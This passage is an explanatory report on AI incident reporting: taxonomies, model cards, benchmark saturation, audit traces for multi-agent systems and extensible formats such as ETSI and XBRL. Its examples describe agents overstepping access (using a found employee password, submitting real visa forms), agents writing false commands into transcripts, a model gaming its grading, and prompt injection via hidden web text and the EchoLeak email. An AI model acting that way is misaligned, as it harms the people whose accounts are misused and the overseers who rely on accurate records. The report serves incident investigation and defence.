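An incident can also be correctly labelled "other". In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three language models sorted incidents into 20 categories or marked them "out of scope". A biased hiring tool is a real AI harm, but it does not belong in a taxonomy of security flaws in language models. Some collections also include events that are barely about AI. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* notes that AIAAIC lists smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre. A batch of such reports would raise the share of "other" even if the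 taxonomy had no faults.

New coding rules can have the same effect. The switch to ICD-10 raised the count for "other and unspecified" cancers by 12.5%, mainly because coders stopped using the order of entries on the death certificate to choose between two cancers.

A low share of incidents coded as "other" is weak evidence that the categories are still current, because coders can nearly always find one that roughly fits. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* puts 329 of the 426 incidents in one domain into a single subdomain, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. None of those 329 counts as "other", but a new kind of scam could easily go unnoticed in a category that holds 77% of its domain.

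An agency could make the signal more reliable by replacing "other" with three choices: no category fits, the report has too little information, or the event is outside the taxonomy's subject. Only the first suggests that the categories are out of date, and staff could propose a new category when several reports marked that way describe the same kind of event. Staff could also check which pairs of categories coders most often confuse, since these may have started to overlap.

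### Re-coding old reports

The most thorough way to restore comparison is to reclassify the old reports. For a new category, this is often the only way to find out when such incidents began. An agency can do this only if it has kept the reports' original wording. On a death certificate, a doctor writes out the chain of conditions that led to the death, and coders classify it afterwards. American statisticians could therefore apply ICD-10 to 1996 deaths, whereas they would have had little to work with if they had kept only the ICD-9 codes.

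Re-coding takes much less staff time with language models. In the American study, the coding software rejected about 20% of the 1996 records, and staff had time to code only 13,703 of those by hand before publication. A current model could attempt every report in an AI incident database, but there is little evidence on how accurately it would code them.

Mengesha and colleagues compared a model with human coders on two questions, one about injuries involving self-driving cars and one about chatbots. The table shows Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

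| Task | Model with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars: does the incident match overall? | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Self-driving cars: was it the right type of event? | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Chatbots: does the incident match overall? | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Chatbots: did it involve the right subject? | 0.41 | 0.51 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku did as well as people on the overall decision but clearly worse at recognising the relevant events involving self-driving cars. The test used only three or four people per question and a single run of the model, which is small and now old. Newer models may well do better, but where people agree with each other only at 0.56, there is no settled answer for any model to match.

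The same tool did much worse at counting harms within each report. It counted 2 cases of harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that described broad patterns instead of single events, one of which was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) used a model to label a larger set of 6,893 texts by how organisations had responded to AI incidents. People checked a random 300, and different prompts produced almost the same overall distribution of labels. This suggests the totals are reliable, but a model can make the same mistake under every prompt. Using several models reduces that risk somewhat. The OWASP study treated incidents on which its three models agreed as more reliable, and an agency could have a person review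 the rest.

Rare categories need the most checking. Suppose 10 of 1,000 old reports describe an agent escaping its test environment. A model that finds all 10 but wrongly flags 2% of the others would add about 20 false cases, so the agency would publish three times the true number. A person could read all 30 flagged reports in an afternoon and remove the errors.

People classifying incidents cannot recover facts that the original report left out. A report from 2023 may not mention an agent's access to passwords because nobody thought to ask. Paeth and colleagues add that some details, such as a system's logs, may be permanently lost. A low count for the early years may therefore reflect gaps in the reports rather than fewer incidents.

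Changing the model that classifies reports is also a kind of revision. If an agency classified its 2026 reports with one model and its 2027 reports with another, differences between the models could look like a trend in incidents. The agency could classify the same reports with both models and publish the ratio of the counts in each category, as health statisticians do when a classification is revised.

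## Model cards and audit logs for systems that act

An agency can reclassify an old incident only from facts that somebody recorded at the time. Many of those facts come from the model card or the audit log. Both formats developed when an AI system received one input and returned one output. An agent may take hundreds of actions between its instructions and the result, so even an accurate card and a complete log may not show what the agent did.

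### The original model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document of one or two pages with nine sections. Its first example describes a program that decides whether the person in a photo is smiling. The program was tested on a public collection of celebrity photos, and the paper reports four error rates by age and gender. One of these, the false discovery rate, is the share of photos labelled "smiling" in which the person was not smiling. It was much higher for older men than for other groups, which a buyer would want to know.

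The numbers are useful because the program is simple. It gives one of two answers, each answer is right or wrong, and no answer affects the next photo. If the buyer's photos resemble the test photos, the error rates predict roughly how well the program will work. The paper's second example, a program that scores how toxic a comment is, is just as narrow.

The table lists the nine sections, what the smile detector's card has in each, and how well the section suits an agent.

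| Section | Smile detector | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, version, type of network | Still works, but covers only one component |
| Intended use | Entertainment and help for blind people; not emotion detection | Weak, because the agent can attempt almost any task |
| Factors | Age and gender; lighting and camera as further possibilities | Works if the factors include tools, permissions and length of task |
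| Metrics | Four error rates | Weak, because a success rate ignores how the agent succeeded |
| Evaluation data | Public photo collection | Works until models master the test |
| Training data | Another part of the same collection | Still works, but omits what the agent later stores in memory |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates by age and gender | Works with the new factors |
| Ethical considerations | The photos show public figures | Still works as free text |
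| Caveats and recommendations | No data on skin type | Still works as free text |

The intended-use section of the model card has become the least useful. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. An honest intended-use entry for one of these agents would be close to "anything a person can do with a computer". Even a narrow entry may not help. The medical wholesaler's agent was supposed to place orders, and it was placing an order when it used an employee's password. That order would have counted as a success in the agent's success rate. A list of permissions would be more useful. It would cover which accounts the agent may use, how much it may spend and which actions need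 a person's approval.

But the developer could not write that list, because the wholesaler chose the tools and gave the agent access to the shared folder. If the wholesaler adds sub-agents to handle parts of a larger task, they may run on models from other companies. Each model may have a good model card even if nobody has described the combined system.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted a new card for every release, and compared versions 1 and 5 of the toxicity program to show how much a model can change. But an agent can also change between releases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes one such case. In May 2025, xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model. Grok then began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A card that described only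 the trained model would not have covered this change. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep change logs for the surrounding software as well as the model.

### What newer documents add

Recent model cards include more about how models behave at work. Google's card for Gemini 4 Argon has data on the model's use inside the company, as Naam (2026) notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Google also tried to tempt the model into sabotaging safety monitoring. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that the model did not do so, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Researchers judged that Claude could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong.

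Buyers of agents need this kind of evidence, but it is harder to compare than the smile detector's error rates. Google's employees do different work from OpenAI's, and outsiders can't repeat a survey of Anthropic's researchers.

The EU's Model Documentation Form, part of the Code of Practice, is closer to the original card. It has fields for the developer's name, release dates, the model's architecture and size, its inputs and outputs, licences, intended uses, training methods and data, and compute and energy use. Companies must update it when relevant facts change and keep old versions for ten years. Most of these facts stay true once training ends, so the form should go out of date slowly.

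For the same reason, it contains little about agents. One field covers the types of system that other firms can build the model into, such as conversational assistants or autonomous systems. No field is specifically for an agent's permissions, memory or conduct during long unattended tasks. Developers of models with systemic risk describe their safety tests in a separate report to the AI Office.

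### Why a benchmark score goes out of date

Nearly every model card includes benchmark scores, which show how a model did on a fixed set of tasks. These scores can stop being informative even if they remain accurate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a benchmark can distinguish models only in the middle of its range. Bad and terrible models both score 0%, good and excellent ones both score 100%, and models now pass through the middle quickly.

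Scores on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, have risen quickly. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% when they introduced the test in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The model could use tools for the newer score, so some of the gain may come from the tools. The test's makers have also issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, so model cards that report a score now need to specify which version was used.

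A common statistical model of tests shows why scores near the top say so little:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If ability rises by 0.4 on this scale, a score of 50% becomes 60%, but a score of 95% becomes only 96.6%. A few badly marked questions could hide an improvement that small.

Harder tests restore the difference for a while, but they cost more and more. According to the LessWrong post, academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost a hundred thousand dollars. Tests for agents cost more because experts have to complete long tasks to show how difficult the tasks are.

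METR has had this problem with its "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. A model card that gave only "12 hours" would suggest far more precision than the estimate has.

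In November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Such tasks are harder to saturate, but somebody has to judge each answer, so two evaluators may give the same model different scores.

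The time horizon is also an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

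Benchmark results may also overstate what a model can do at work. At an 80% success rate, Naam found that time horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from Naam's method, which derives the benchmark estimates from scores on a capability index. The gap is still large enough that a buyer should care whether a model card's results come from tests or real work.

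#### Scores that depend on the budget

A model's score on a single test also depends on how much computation the tester allows. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes older reasoning models from some newer ones. If training allowed at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task, an older model such as OpenAI's o1 probably gained nothing from using more during a test. Some newer models keep improving at a million tokens or more, far more than they used in training.

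Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks at $10 a task, 35% at $100 and 50% at $1,000. A developer that tested at $10 can truthfully put 20% on the card, but a criminal group that spent $1,000 a task could complete 50% with the same model. Tillman thinks this makes it much harder to test for dangerous capabilities, and expects the effect to be strongest where a model can easily recognise partial progress, as in mathematics and hacking.

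A developer could publish scores at several budgets, along with the test's version, the tools allowed and the margin of error. This would show whether the score was still rising when testing stopped, but not how far it would eventually rise. A regulator would have to decide how large an attacker's budget to plan for.

### What a chat log leaves out

An investigator needs to know what the agent did, regardless of the predictions in its model card. A chatbot's log typically records each request and reply, with the time and the user's account. That is often enough, because when a chatbot causes harm, the harmful content is usually in the reply.

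An agent usually does harm through its actions. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. A chat log could show an instruction to complete a form and a reply that the form was complete, which would look like a success, but the website's address would reveal the mistake.

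Ezell and colleagues list what investigators need to explain such an event:

- **Activity logs** contain everything that goes into and out of the model and the surrounding software: instructions, web pages, written reasoning, actions and the decisions of safety filters.
- **System documentation** includes the exact version, its settings and recent changes. In serious cases investigators may also need access to the system itself, so that they can recreate the event.
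- **Tool information** covers what each tool allowed, how the agent gained access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping basket.

They apply the list to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. Public notices described the flaw but not why Copilot had followed the email's instructions. To find out, investigators would need the email, the prompts that passed between Copilot's components, its written reasoning and its outputs. The written reasoning is valuable but not conclusive, because it does not always match how a model reached its decision.

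### One task among three agents

Ezell and colleagues recommend logs for every model in a system, but they say little about how one agent hands work to another. Suppose the medical wholesaler replaces its single agent with three: a coordinator that takes instructions from the night manager, a researcher that compares suppliers, and a buyer that places orders.

The manager asks for syringes by Friday. The researcher opens a supplier's delivery page, where an attacker has hidden a line telling AI agents to use a staff login for urgent orders. The researcher repeats the instruction in its advice, which the coordinator passes on to the buyer. The buyer finds an employee's password and uses it to log in to the supplier's internal system.

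An old log might record the instruction each agent received and its final answer, all under the wholesaler's one account. A trace records every step and which step started it:

| Step | Started by | Agent | Action | Permission used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Night manager | Coordinator | Accepts the restocking task | Manager's account, €5,000 limit |
| 2 | Step 1 | Researcher | Begins comparing suppliers | Read-only web access |
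| 3 | Step 2 | Researcher | Opens the delivery page | Read-only web access |
| 4 | Step 1 | Buyer | Begins the order, using the researcher's advice | Wholesaler's ordering account |
| 5 | Step 4 | Buyer | Opens a password file | Shared-folder access |
| 6 | Step 4 | Buyer | Logs in to the supplier's system | An employee's password |

An investigator would get quite different answers from the two records:

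| Question | Old log | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| What did the manager ask for? | Syringes by Friday | Syringes by Friday |
| Which agent logged in? | Unknown | The buyer |
| Who gave that agent its task? | A guess from the times | The coordinator |
| Whose permission did it use? | Unknown | An employee's |
| Where did the staff-login advice come from? | The researcher | The supplier's page, if the trace kept its text |
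| Why did the coordinator pass it on? | Unknown | Perhaps clear, if the trace kept its reasoning |
| Did another customer's order suffer? | Unknown | Unknown without the supplier's records |

The source of the advice affects how the company should classify the event. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for companies that train and test advanced agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's controls. An action that follows an attacker's hidden text counts as instructed, so the agencies would not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. With only the old log, the wholesaler would probably conclude that the buyer had acted on its own.

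The trace also shows only that step 4 started from step 1, not that the harmful advice came from step 3. A record of who assigned work to whom does not show how information spread, so each step also needs a way to cite its sources. This matters more when agents communicate in ways nobody planned, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face breach. Investigators can reconstruct such contact only if the log records what each agent reads from and writes to shared storage.

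### Which agent did it?

The trace can identify the buyer because the wholesaler runs all three agents. The supplier's log records the login under the employee's name, so the supplier may spend days questioning that person before anyone suspects an agent.

An operator could provide the traceability that GovAI wants by giving every agent a signed digital identity to present to the websites it visits. The identity would need to specify the operator, the model version and the run, because a company may start hundreds of copies of the same agent at once. This would help trace ordinary mistakes, but an agent that logs in with somebody else's password presents that person's identity instead.

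Operators therefore need their own record of outgoing connections. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway and setting up a channel for reports from affected outsiders. The supplier could then give the wholesaler the time and network address of the login, and the wholesaler could search its records for the responsible agent. This works only if the two companies' clocks are synchronized and neither has deleted its records.

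### Current rules and formats for logs

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetimes, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act sets minimum contents for logs only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. For other high-risk systems, it does not specify whether logs must show delegation or permissions.

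These duties do not apply yet. An amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An agent that orders syringes probably isn't high-risk, so the Act may never require the wholesaler to keep a log. The more detailed international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is still a final draft.

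OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, already provides a usable format. It defines traces much like the one in the example, in which each step has an identifier and a link to its parent. Its conventions for generative AI add standard names for starting an agent, calling a tool and recording which agent acted. In late 2025 the project still labelled these conventions as in development, so the names could change.

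The conventions also advise against recording prompts and outputs by default, because they may be sensitive or very large. A company that kept the default could find out that the buyer had logged in and who had given it the task, but it would probably not have the text of the supplier's page and so would miss the attack. A regulator that required only "OpenTelemetry traces" would let the company decide whether to record prompts and outputs.

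### Protecting logs from changes

An investigator also has to know whether anyone has altered the log. Tamper-evident logs use a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data and that changes if the data changes. Each entry's hash includes the one before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

If someone edits entry 5, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The owner of the log could still hide the edit by recalculating the whole chain. To guard against this, a company can send the latest hash to an outsider every hour. The outsider learns nothing about the contents but can later prove that an earlier entry has changed.

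A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the log includes everything. It would have preserved the false commands that some of OpenAI's agents put in their transcripts in July 2026. The record needs to come from something the agent can't control, such as the network gateway or operating system, and investigators should compare it with the agent's own account.

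### Privacy and storage

A full trace is unusually intrusive. The buyer's log would contain the employee's password, and an agent that handles email would copy private messages into its log. Ezell and colleagues suggest including only redacted logs or non-sensitive details in incident reports, while developers keep the complete version for investigators. Passwords should be left out of even the complete version, which can show which password an agent used without storing the password itself.

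The storage an audit log needs depends heavily on its design. Suppose an agent calls its model every 20 seconds for eight hours, which is 1,440 calls. If each call includes 100,000 tokens, or about 400 kilobytes of text, storing every input in full takes 576 megabytes. But most of each input repeats the previous one. If only 8 kilobytes are new each time, storing just the additions takes about 11.5 megabytes. For 1,000 agents, the totals are 576 gigabytes and about 11.5 gigabytes per eight-hour run.

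Deleting logs early saves money and protects privacy, but investigators may not know what they need until months later. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. In the Hugging Face case, 69 days passed between the first warning sign and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were responsible. If OpenAI had deleted its test logs after 30 days, it would have lost the earliest evidence more than a month before anyone knew it was important.

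Companies could keep basic details, such as times, agents, actions and permissions, for years and delete the full text sooner. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs longer when an agent can spend money or does other risky work, and extending the period once an investigation begins. Engineers also need to copy evidence before making repairs, because repairs can erase it, as OpenAI's repairs did in July.

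Some customers negotiate agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues would make these agreements harder to get, because such agreements can rule out a thorough investigation. A hospital might have excellent privacy reasons for wanting one, but an agent's mistake there could kill somebody. The hospital could keep the log itself, but it would still have to give investigators access. The developer might also hold the only record of what happened inside its own software.

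## Formats that can take new fields

The trace of the wholesaler's three agents needed columns for the permission each agent used and the step that started it. Someone drafting a format only for chatbots would have had little reason to include either. Later AI systems will need columns that nobody has thought of yet, so a format has to allow new fields.

A format is extensible if its rules specify where new information goes and what a receiver must do with information it does not recognise. The receiver may be a person, a database or another agency's software. An extensible format gives each new fact its own label, so software can find the fact and set it aside before anyone has programmed it to interpret the label. Vague formats can look extensible because they also accept anything, but they don't label new facts this way. California's "short and plain statement" could describe a stolen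 password, a hijacked research cluster or an event nobody has imagined, but a program can't easily tell which of these a given statement describes.

The familiar "other (specify)" option is only half extensible. It settles where the new fact goes, but not what happens to it afterwards.

### Ways to make room

Drafters must first decide what a receiver does with a field it doesn't recognize. It can ignore the field, as email software does, so that old programs keep working when fields are added. This is risky for an incident report because the loss may go unnoticed. Rejecting the whole report makes the fault obvious, but a company with a deadline may then refile under an old category, and the new information is lost anyway. A better rule for incident reports is to store the unfamiliar field unchanged, flag it for a person and pass it on to any other agency that gets the report. Serious incidents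 are rare enough for staff to look at every flag.

Some new fields can't be safely ignored. Suppose a company files a report with a new field that means "this replaces report 114". A database that ignores the field will count the incident twice. The digital certificates that identify secure websites deal with this problem by marking each added item as critical or not. Software must reject a certificate that contains a critical item it can't process, but it may skip unfamiliar items that aren't critical. An incident format could use the same mark, but instead of rejecting a report with an unfamiliar critical field, the database would hold it uncounted until a person read it. If companies could mark any field as critical, staff would soon have a long queue of reports to read, so the format should reserve the mark for fields that change the meaning of other fields.

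A standard can keep its list of permitted values in a separate public registry, so that somebody can update the list without reopening the standard's text. A registry also helps prevent two people from giving the same code different meanings, as happened with the Canon printers and extension number 40. The OECD's form already takes its industry codes from an outside list, the United Nations' International Standard Industrial Classification. A code's meaning can change between editions of such a list, so the receiver needs to know which edition the sender used.

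A version number for the whole format helps only if the drafters define what a change in the number means. Many software projects use three-part version numbers, in which a change to the first part means that old programs may fail and a change to the second means that the new version only adds things. If a reporting format followed the same rule, a database built for version 1.2 could accept a report in version 1.5 and set aside one in version 2.0.

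Drafters can also keep the required core small and put everything else in optional modules. A module for agents might have fields for permissions and delegation, and a company whose incident involved no agent would never see it. Wei and Heim point to MedWatch, the American system for reporting problems with medicines, which offers different formats to different kinds of reporter. Modules can also repeat. In the template that Sidhu and colleagues propose, the reporter fills in one block of questions for each AI system that may have contributed to the incident, so the same form can cover any number of systems.

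All of these designs still need free text beside the coded fields, because a fact that has no label yet can't be recorded anywhere else. Free text also lets an agency re-code old reports later. But once the same fact appears in several descriptions, it needs its own field.

### The OECD's core

The OECD framework is the nearest thing to a shared core for AI incident reports. Its seven mandatory criteria are:

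- the title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm.

The other 22 fields are optional, including the date, the country, the AI system's name and the organisation that developed or deployed it. A company could therefore file a valid report of serious harm without these four. An agency that adopts the framework should make them mandatory too.

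Perset and colleagues chose ten of the 29 criteria because at least three of the four schemes they compared already used them. They added the other 19 to fill gaps. Recurrence across schemes is a reasonable test of shared needs, but it favours facts that older databases already recorded. The criteria on autonomy and on interaction between AI systems are among the 19 additions.

The framework has no field for its own version. If the OECD adds a thirtieth criterion, a reader of an old report will not be able to tell from the form whether the reporter skipped it or never saw it.

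### ETSI's two records

ETSI turned the OECD's framework into a format for software in March 2026. The central document, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (TS 104 158-2, 2026), defines a "common container", a record with 30 fields made up of the OECD's 29 criteria and a version number. Eight fields are compulsory: the version number and the seven criteria that the OECD makes compulsory.

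The companion document, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), or TS 104 158-1, defines a much smaller record that points to a resource, such as a database of incidents, a specification for reports or another list of records. Five of its seven fields are compulsory: the version and the resource's type, name, address and contact. Anyone can run a list of these records and copy other people's lists. ETSI borrowed this arrangement from Global CVE, a decentralised scheme for cataloguing software vulnerabilities.

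ETSI's drafters expected requirements to keep changing, and they found that people concerned with AI safety needed different information from people concerned with AI security. So they planned for growth mainly by adding whole formats, such as the container for security incidents covered in the standard's third part. A group that wanted to record agents' permissions could publish an agent container and list it beside the common one, without asking ETSI to revise anything.

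The link between containers is weak because none of the 30 fields in the common container holds the AI incident identifier that Part 1 defines. An agency that received a common report and an agent report about the same incident would have to match them by title, date or description. The common container also has no field for the filing date, so it holds only one of the three invariants suggested earlier, the reporter's name.

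Within the common container, ETSI's text is more open to new values than its schema. The text lists values for 14 fields and lets reporters enter something else in all of them except the field for AI principles. The machine-readable schema in the annex, which is also binding, allows only the listed values in all 14. Software built from the annex would therefore reject a new type of harm that the text allows. Part 1 has the same contradiction in its list of resource types.

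A new field would pass a check against ETSI's schema. The schema is written in JSON Schema, a common language for describing data formats, which allows unlisted fields unless the schema's author forbids them, and ETSI did not. But ETSI does not require the receiver to keep the new field or show it to anyone.

One of ETSI's own fields could get lost this way. The text calls the field for incidents with several AI systems "AICIECCmultipleSystems", but the schema has an extra "A" at the start. A company that followed the text would send a field that the schema does not list, and a database built from the schema could drop it without an error message. The annex also lacks several commas and quotation marks, so a program can't load it until someone adds them. ETSI could correct these ordinary first-edition mistakes in an afternoon, but they will be harder to correct once several companies have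 built products around their own fixes.

ETSI's lists have already diverged from the OECD's. The severity list omits "disaster" and includes "incident" twice. The task list omits content generation, so it has no matching code for an incident involving an image generator.

| Mechanism | OECD framework | ETSI common container |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown fields | No rule | Pass the schema's check; no rule for receivers |
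| Marks for essential fields | None | None |
| Outside lists | UN industry codes | UN industry codes, plus catalogues of other formats |
| Version number | None | Compulsory, but ETSI does not define what each number means |
| Required core | 7 of 29 criteria | 8 of 30 fields |
| Free text | Yes, but five of the answers have a length limit | Yes, with no limits |

ETSI improved on the OECD in the last row. The OECD allows only a short answer about how several AI systems interacted, which is often the hardest part of an agent incident to explain.

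### Custom tags in company accounts

Financial regulators have much longer experience with a format that companies can extend. XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) attaches a tag to each figure in a company's accounts so that software can tell revenue from debt. Companies choose tags from a standard list and may add their own. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allows a custom tag only if no appropriate standard tag exists, and disliking the standard tag's label is not a good enough reason to create one.

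Companies still create many custom tags. They made up an average of 20% of the line-item tags in annual reports in 2014 and 19% in 2016, according to Compliance Week. The SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024), a series of staff analyses, gives 18% for 2017 and 17% for 2019. The industry group XBRL US (2025) reports 18% for 2023 and 17% for 2024. The figures are not fully comparable, because SEC staff excluded text-related tags from some of the earlier counts and do not list that exclusion in the later ones. Still, ten years of a strict rule and yearly updates to the standard list seem to have lowered the rate by only about three percentage points.

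Custom tags are far more common outside the main financial statements. XBRL US (2020) reported that among companies that filed in the United States under international accounting rules in 2019, custom tags made up 19% of the tags in the financial statements but 42% once the footnotes were included. Footnotes explain what is particular to one company. Incident reports are probably more like footnotes than balance sheets, so the operators of an AI registry should expect heavy use of custom types, especially in its first years.

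Some custom tags exist because the person who prepared the accounts didn't know the list well. The SEC's *Staff Observations of Custom Tag Rates* (2014) found that the rate of custom tags had fallen steadily among the largest companies but not among smaller ones. Of the companies in the sample that used custom tags for more than half of their items, 96% were smaller companies, and staff thought the immature market for filing software was partly responsible. *Socio-technical dynamics of XBRL extensions in Europe* (Zvekan, 2025) analysed 2,448 European filings and also found higher rates among smaller firms. Companies that relied on outside service providers were more likely to have unnecessary custom tags.

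A medical wholesaler that only ever files one incident report will not know which incident types the registry already has. A search box that suggests existing types as the reporter writes would probably prevent more unnecessary new types than a stricter rule would.

Custom tags make companies harder to compare. The SEC has said that they "could potentially reduce" comparability, and XBRL International, which maintains the standard, says in *Enhancing Comparability with Anchoring* (2024) that they do. If two companies invent different tags for hybrid capital (a mixture of debt and equity), software treats them as unrelated items. Analysts can sort such tags by hand or by matching their labels, but this takes a long time.

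### Anchoring a custom tag

European regulators accepted that companies need custom tags and focused on making them easier to interpret. A European Commission regulation (2019) requires a company to link, or anchor, each custom tag in its main financial statements to the standard tag with the closest wider meaning. The company may add its own labels to standard tags but may not replace the official ones. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), describes its standard list as a starting point from which companies build their own, with additions "in a controlled manner". ESMA was the first regulator to require anchoring.

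Guidance from XBRL International works through the case of a company that owns flight equipment. The standard list has no tag for this, so the company creates one and has to choose an anchor:

- "Non-current assets" is true but too wide, because a narrower standard tag also fits.
- "Other property, plant and equipment" is wrong, because by definition it leaves out anything that the company lists separately.
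- "Property, plant and equipment" is the closest wider tag, so the company uses that.

Some custom items combine two standard ones. A company that reports "share capital and share premium" as a single figure anchors it to the broader tag for shareholders' equity and to the two narrower tags it combines. Subtotals need no anchor, and neither do detailed tags that a company adds voluntarily to its notes.

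Anchors have made it easier to find the kinds of custom tags that companies repeatedly create. In a sample of 3,100 European reports from 2021, XBRL International found more than 900 custom tags anchored to equity. Grouping these by the similarity of their labels produced a cluster about hybrid capital from several companies, which suggests that the standard list needs a tag for it. Before drawing such conclusions, analysts have to remove custom tags that a later edition of the list already covers and those that duplicated a standard tag from the start. An AI agency could use the same procedure to find new types of incident.

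However, anchoring works badly where the standard list has only very general tags. The software firm CoreFiling (2021) found that the most common anchors were cash flow from investing, used in 38% of filings, and cash flow from financing, used in 35%. XBRL International finds that custom tags under these anchors often have little in common, so an analyst learns almost nothing from the anchor. A tag like "security incident" would be just as unhelpful as an anchor in an AI registry.

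Companies also get anchors wrong or leave them out. The FRC, Britain's accounting regulator, warned in its 2024/25 review that inaccurate anchors leave readers unsure which standard item to use when comparing a company with its peers. Zvekan found unanchored elements in 14.1% of filings, though some of these elements may be subtotals or other exceptions the law allows.

Anchoring also does not seem to make custom tags much rarer. IRIS CARBON, which sells filing software, found just over 8,000 custom tags among more than 50,000 tagged items in 447 early European filings, or roughly 16%. That is close to the American rate, although the accounting rules differ. These counts show that analysts can group custom tags by their anchors, but they do not measure how much more accurately investors compare companies as a result.

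### One unfamiliar report, two receivers

Incident types could work in the same way. Suppose a public registry includes "unauthorised access to a computer system" but nothing more specific for AI agents. The wholesaler reports its agent's login under a type of its own, "agent used a password it found". One agency's software still uses this edition of the registry. Another agency uses a later edition, which adds "agent used credentials nobody gave it" as a kind of unauthorised access and lists the wholesaler's type as an equivalent.

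| | Old receiver | New receiver |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | Stores the report under "unrecognised type" | Counts it under the new type and under unauthorised access |
| Anchor to "unauthorised access" | Counts it under unauthorised access and flags the unfamiliar type | Counts it under the new type and under unauthorised access |

The registry now supplies the same link, so the anchor makes no difference to the new receiver here. The anchor would still help if another company had invented a name that the editors missed.

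The old receiver benefits much more. Suppose it gets 60 ordinary reports of unauthorised access in a year and 15 that involve agents with found passwords. The next year, it updates its software and receives the same mix of reports. Without anchors, its published total rises from 60 to 75, a 25% increase caused only by the update. With anchors, the total is 75 in both years. Staff could later correct the series without anchors by estimating a comparability ratio, but anchors make that unnecessary for this total.

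The flags do not give an official count of the new type for the earlier year, but they show staff which 15 reports to read if they want one.

An AI registry would need a few rules that accounting mostly doesn't need. Figures in accounts have to add up, which helps analysts check where an item belongs, but an incident can belong in two places. If hidden text on a supplier's page led the agent to the password, the event was both an attack on the agent and unauthorised access. The new type could have an anchor to each, as long as the agency counted the event only once in its overall total. The registry should also refuse anchors to "other" and to its broadest headings whenever a closer type exists, because hurried reporters will otherwise use them for everything.

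### Drills with unfamiliar reports

These rules don't help if the software has never had to apply them. Suppose a state receives five incident reports a year and one in ten contains a new field. Its database would receive an unfamiliar field about once every two years, and the programmers who built it might have left before the first failure. If ten developers each filed one practice report a quarter with an unfamiliar field in it, the database would receive 40 a year.

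Such drills would do for reporting what grease does for TLS, with reserved types and field names in place of reserved TLS values. One practice report might contain:

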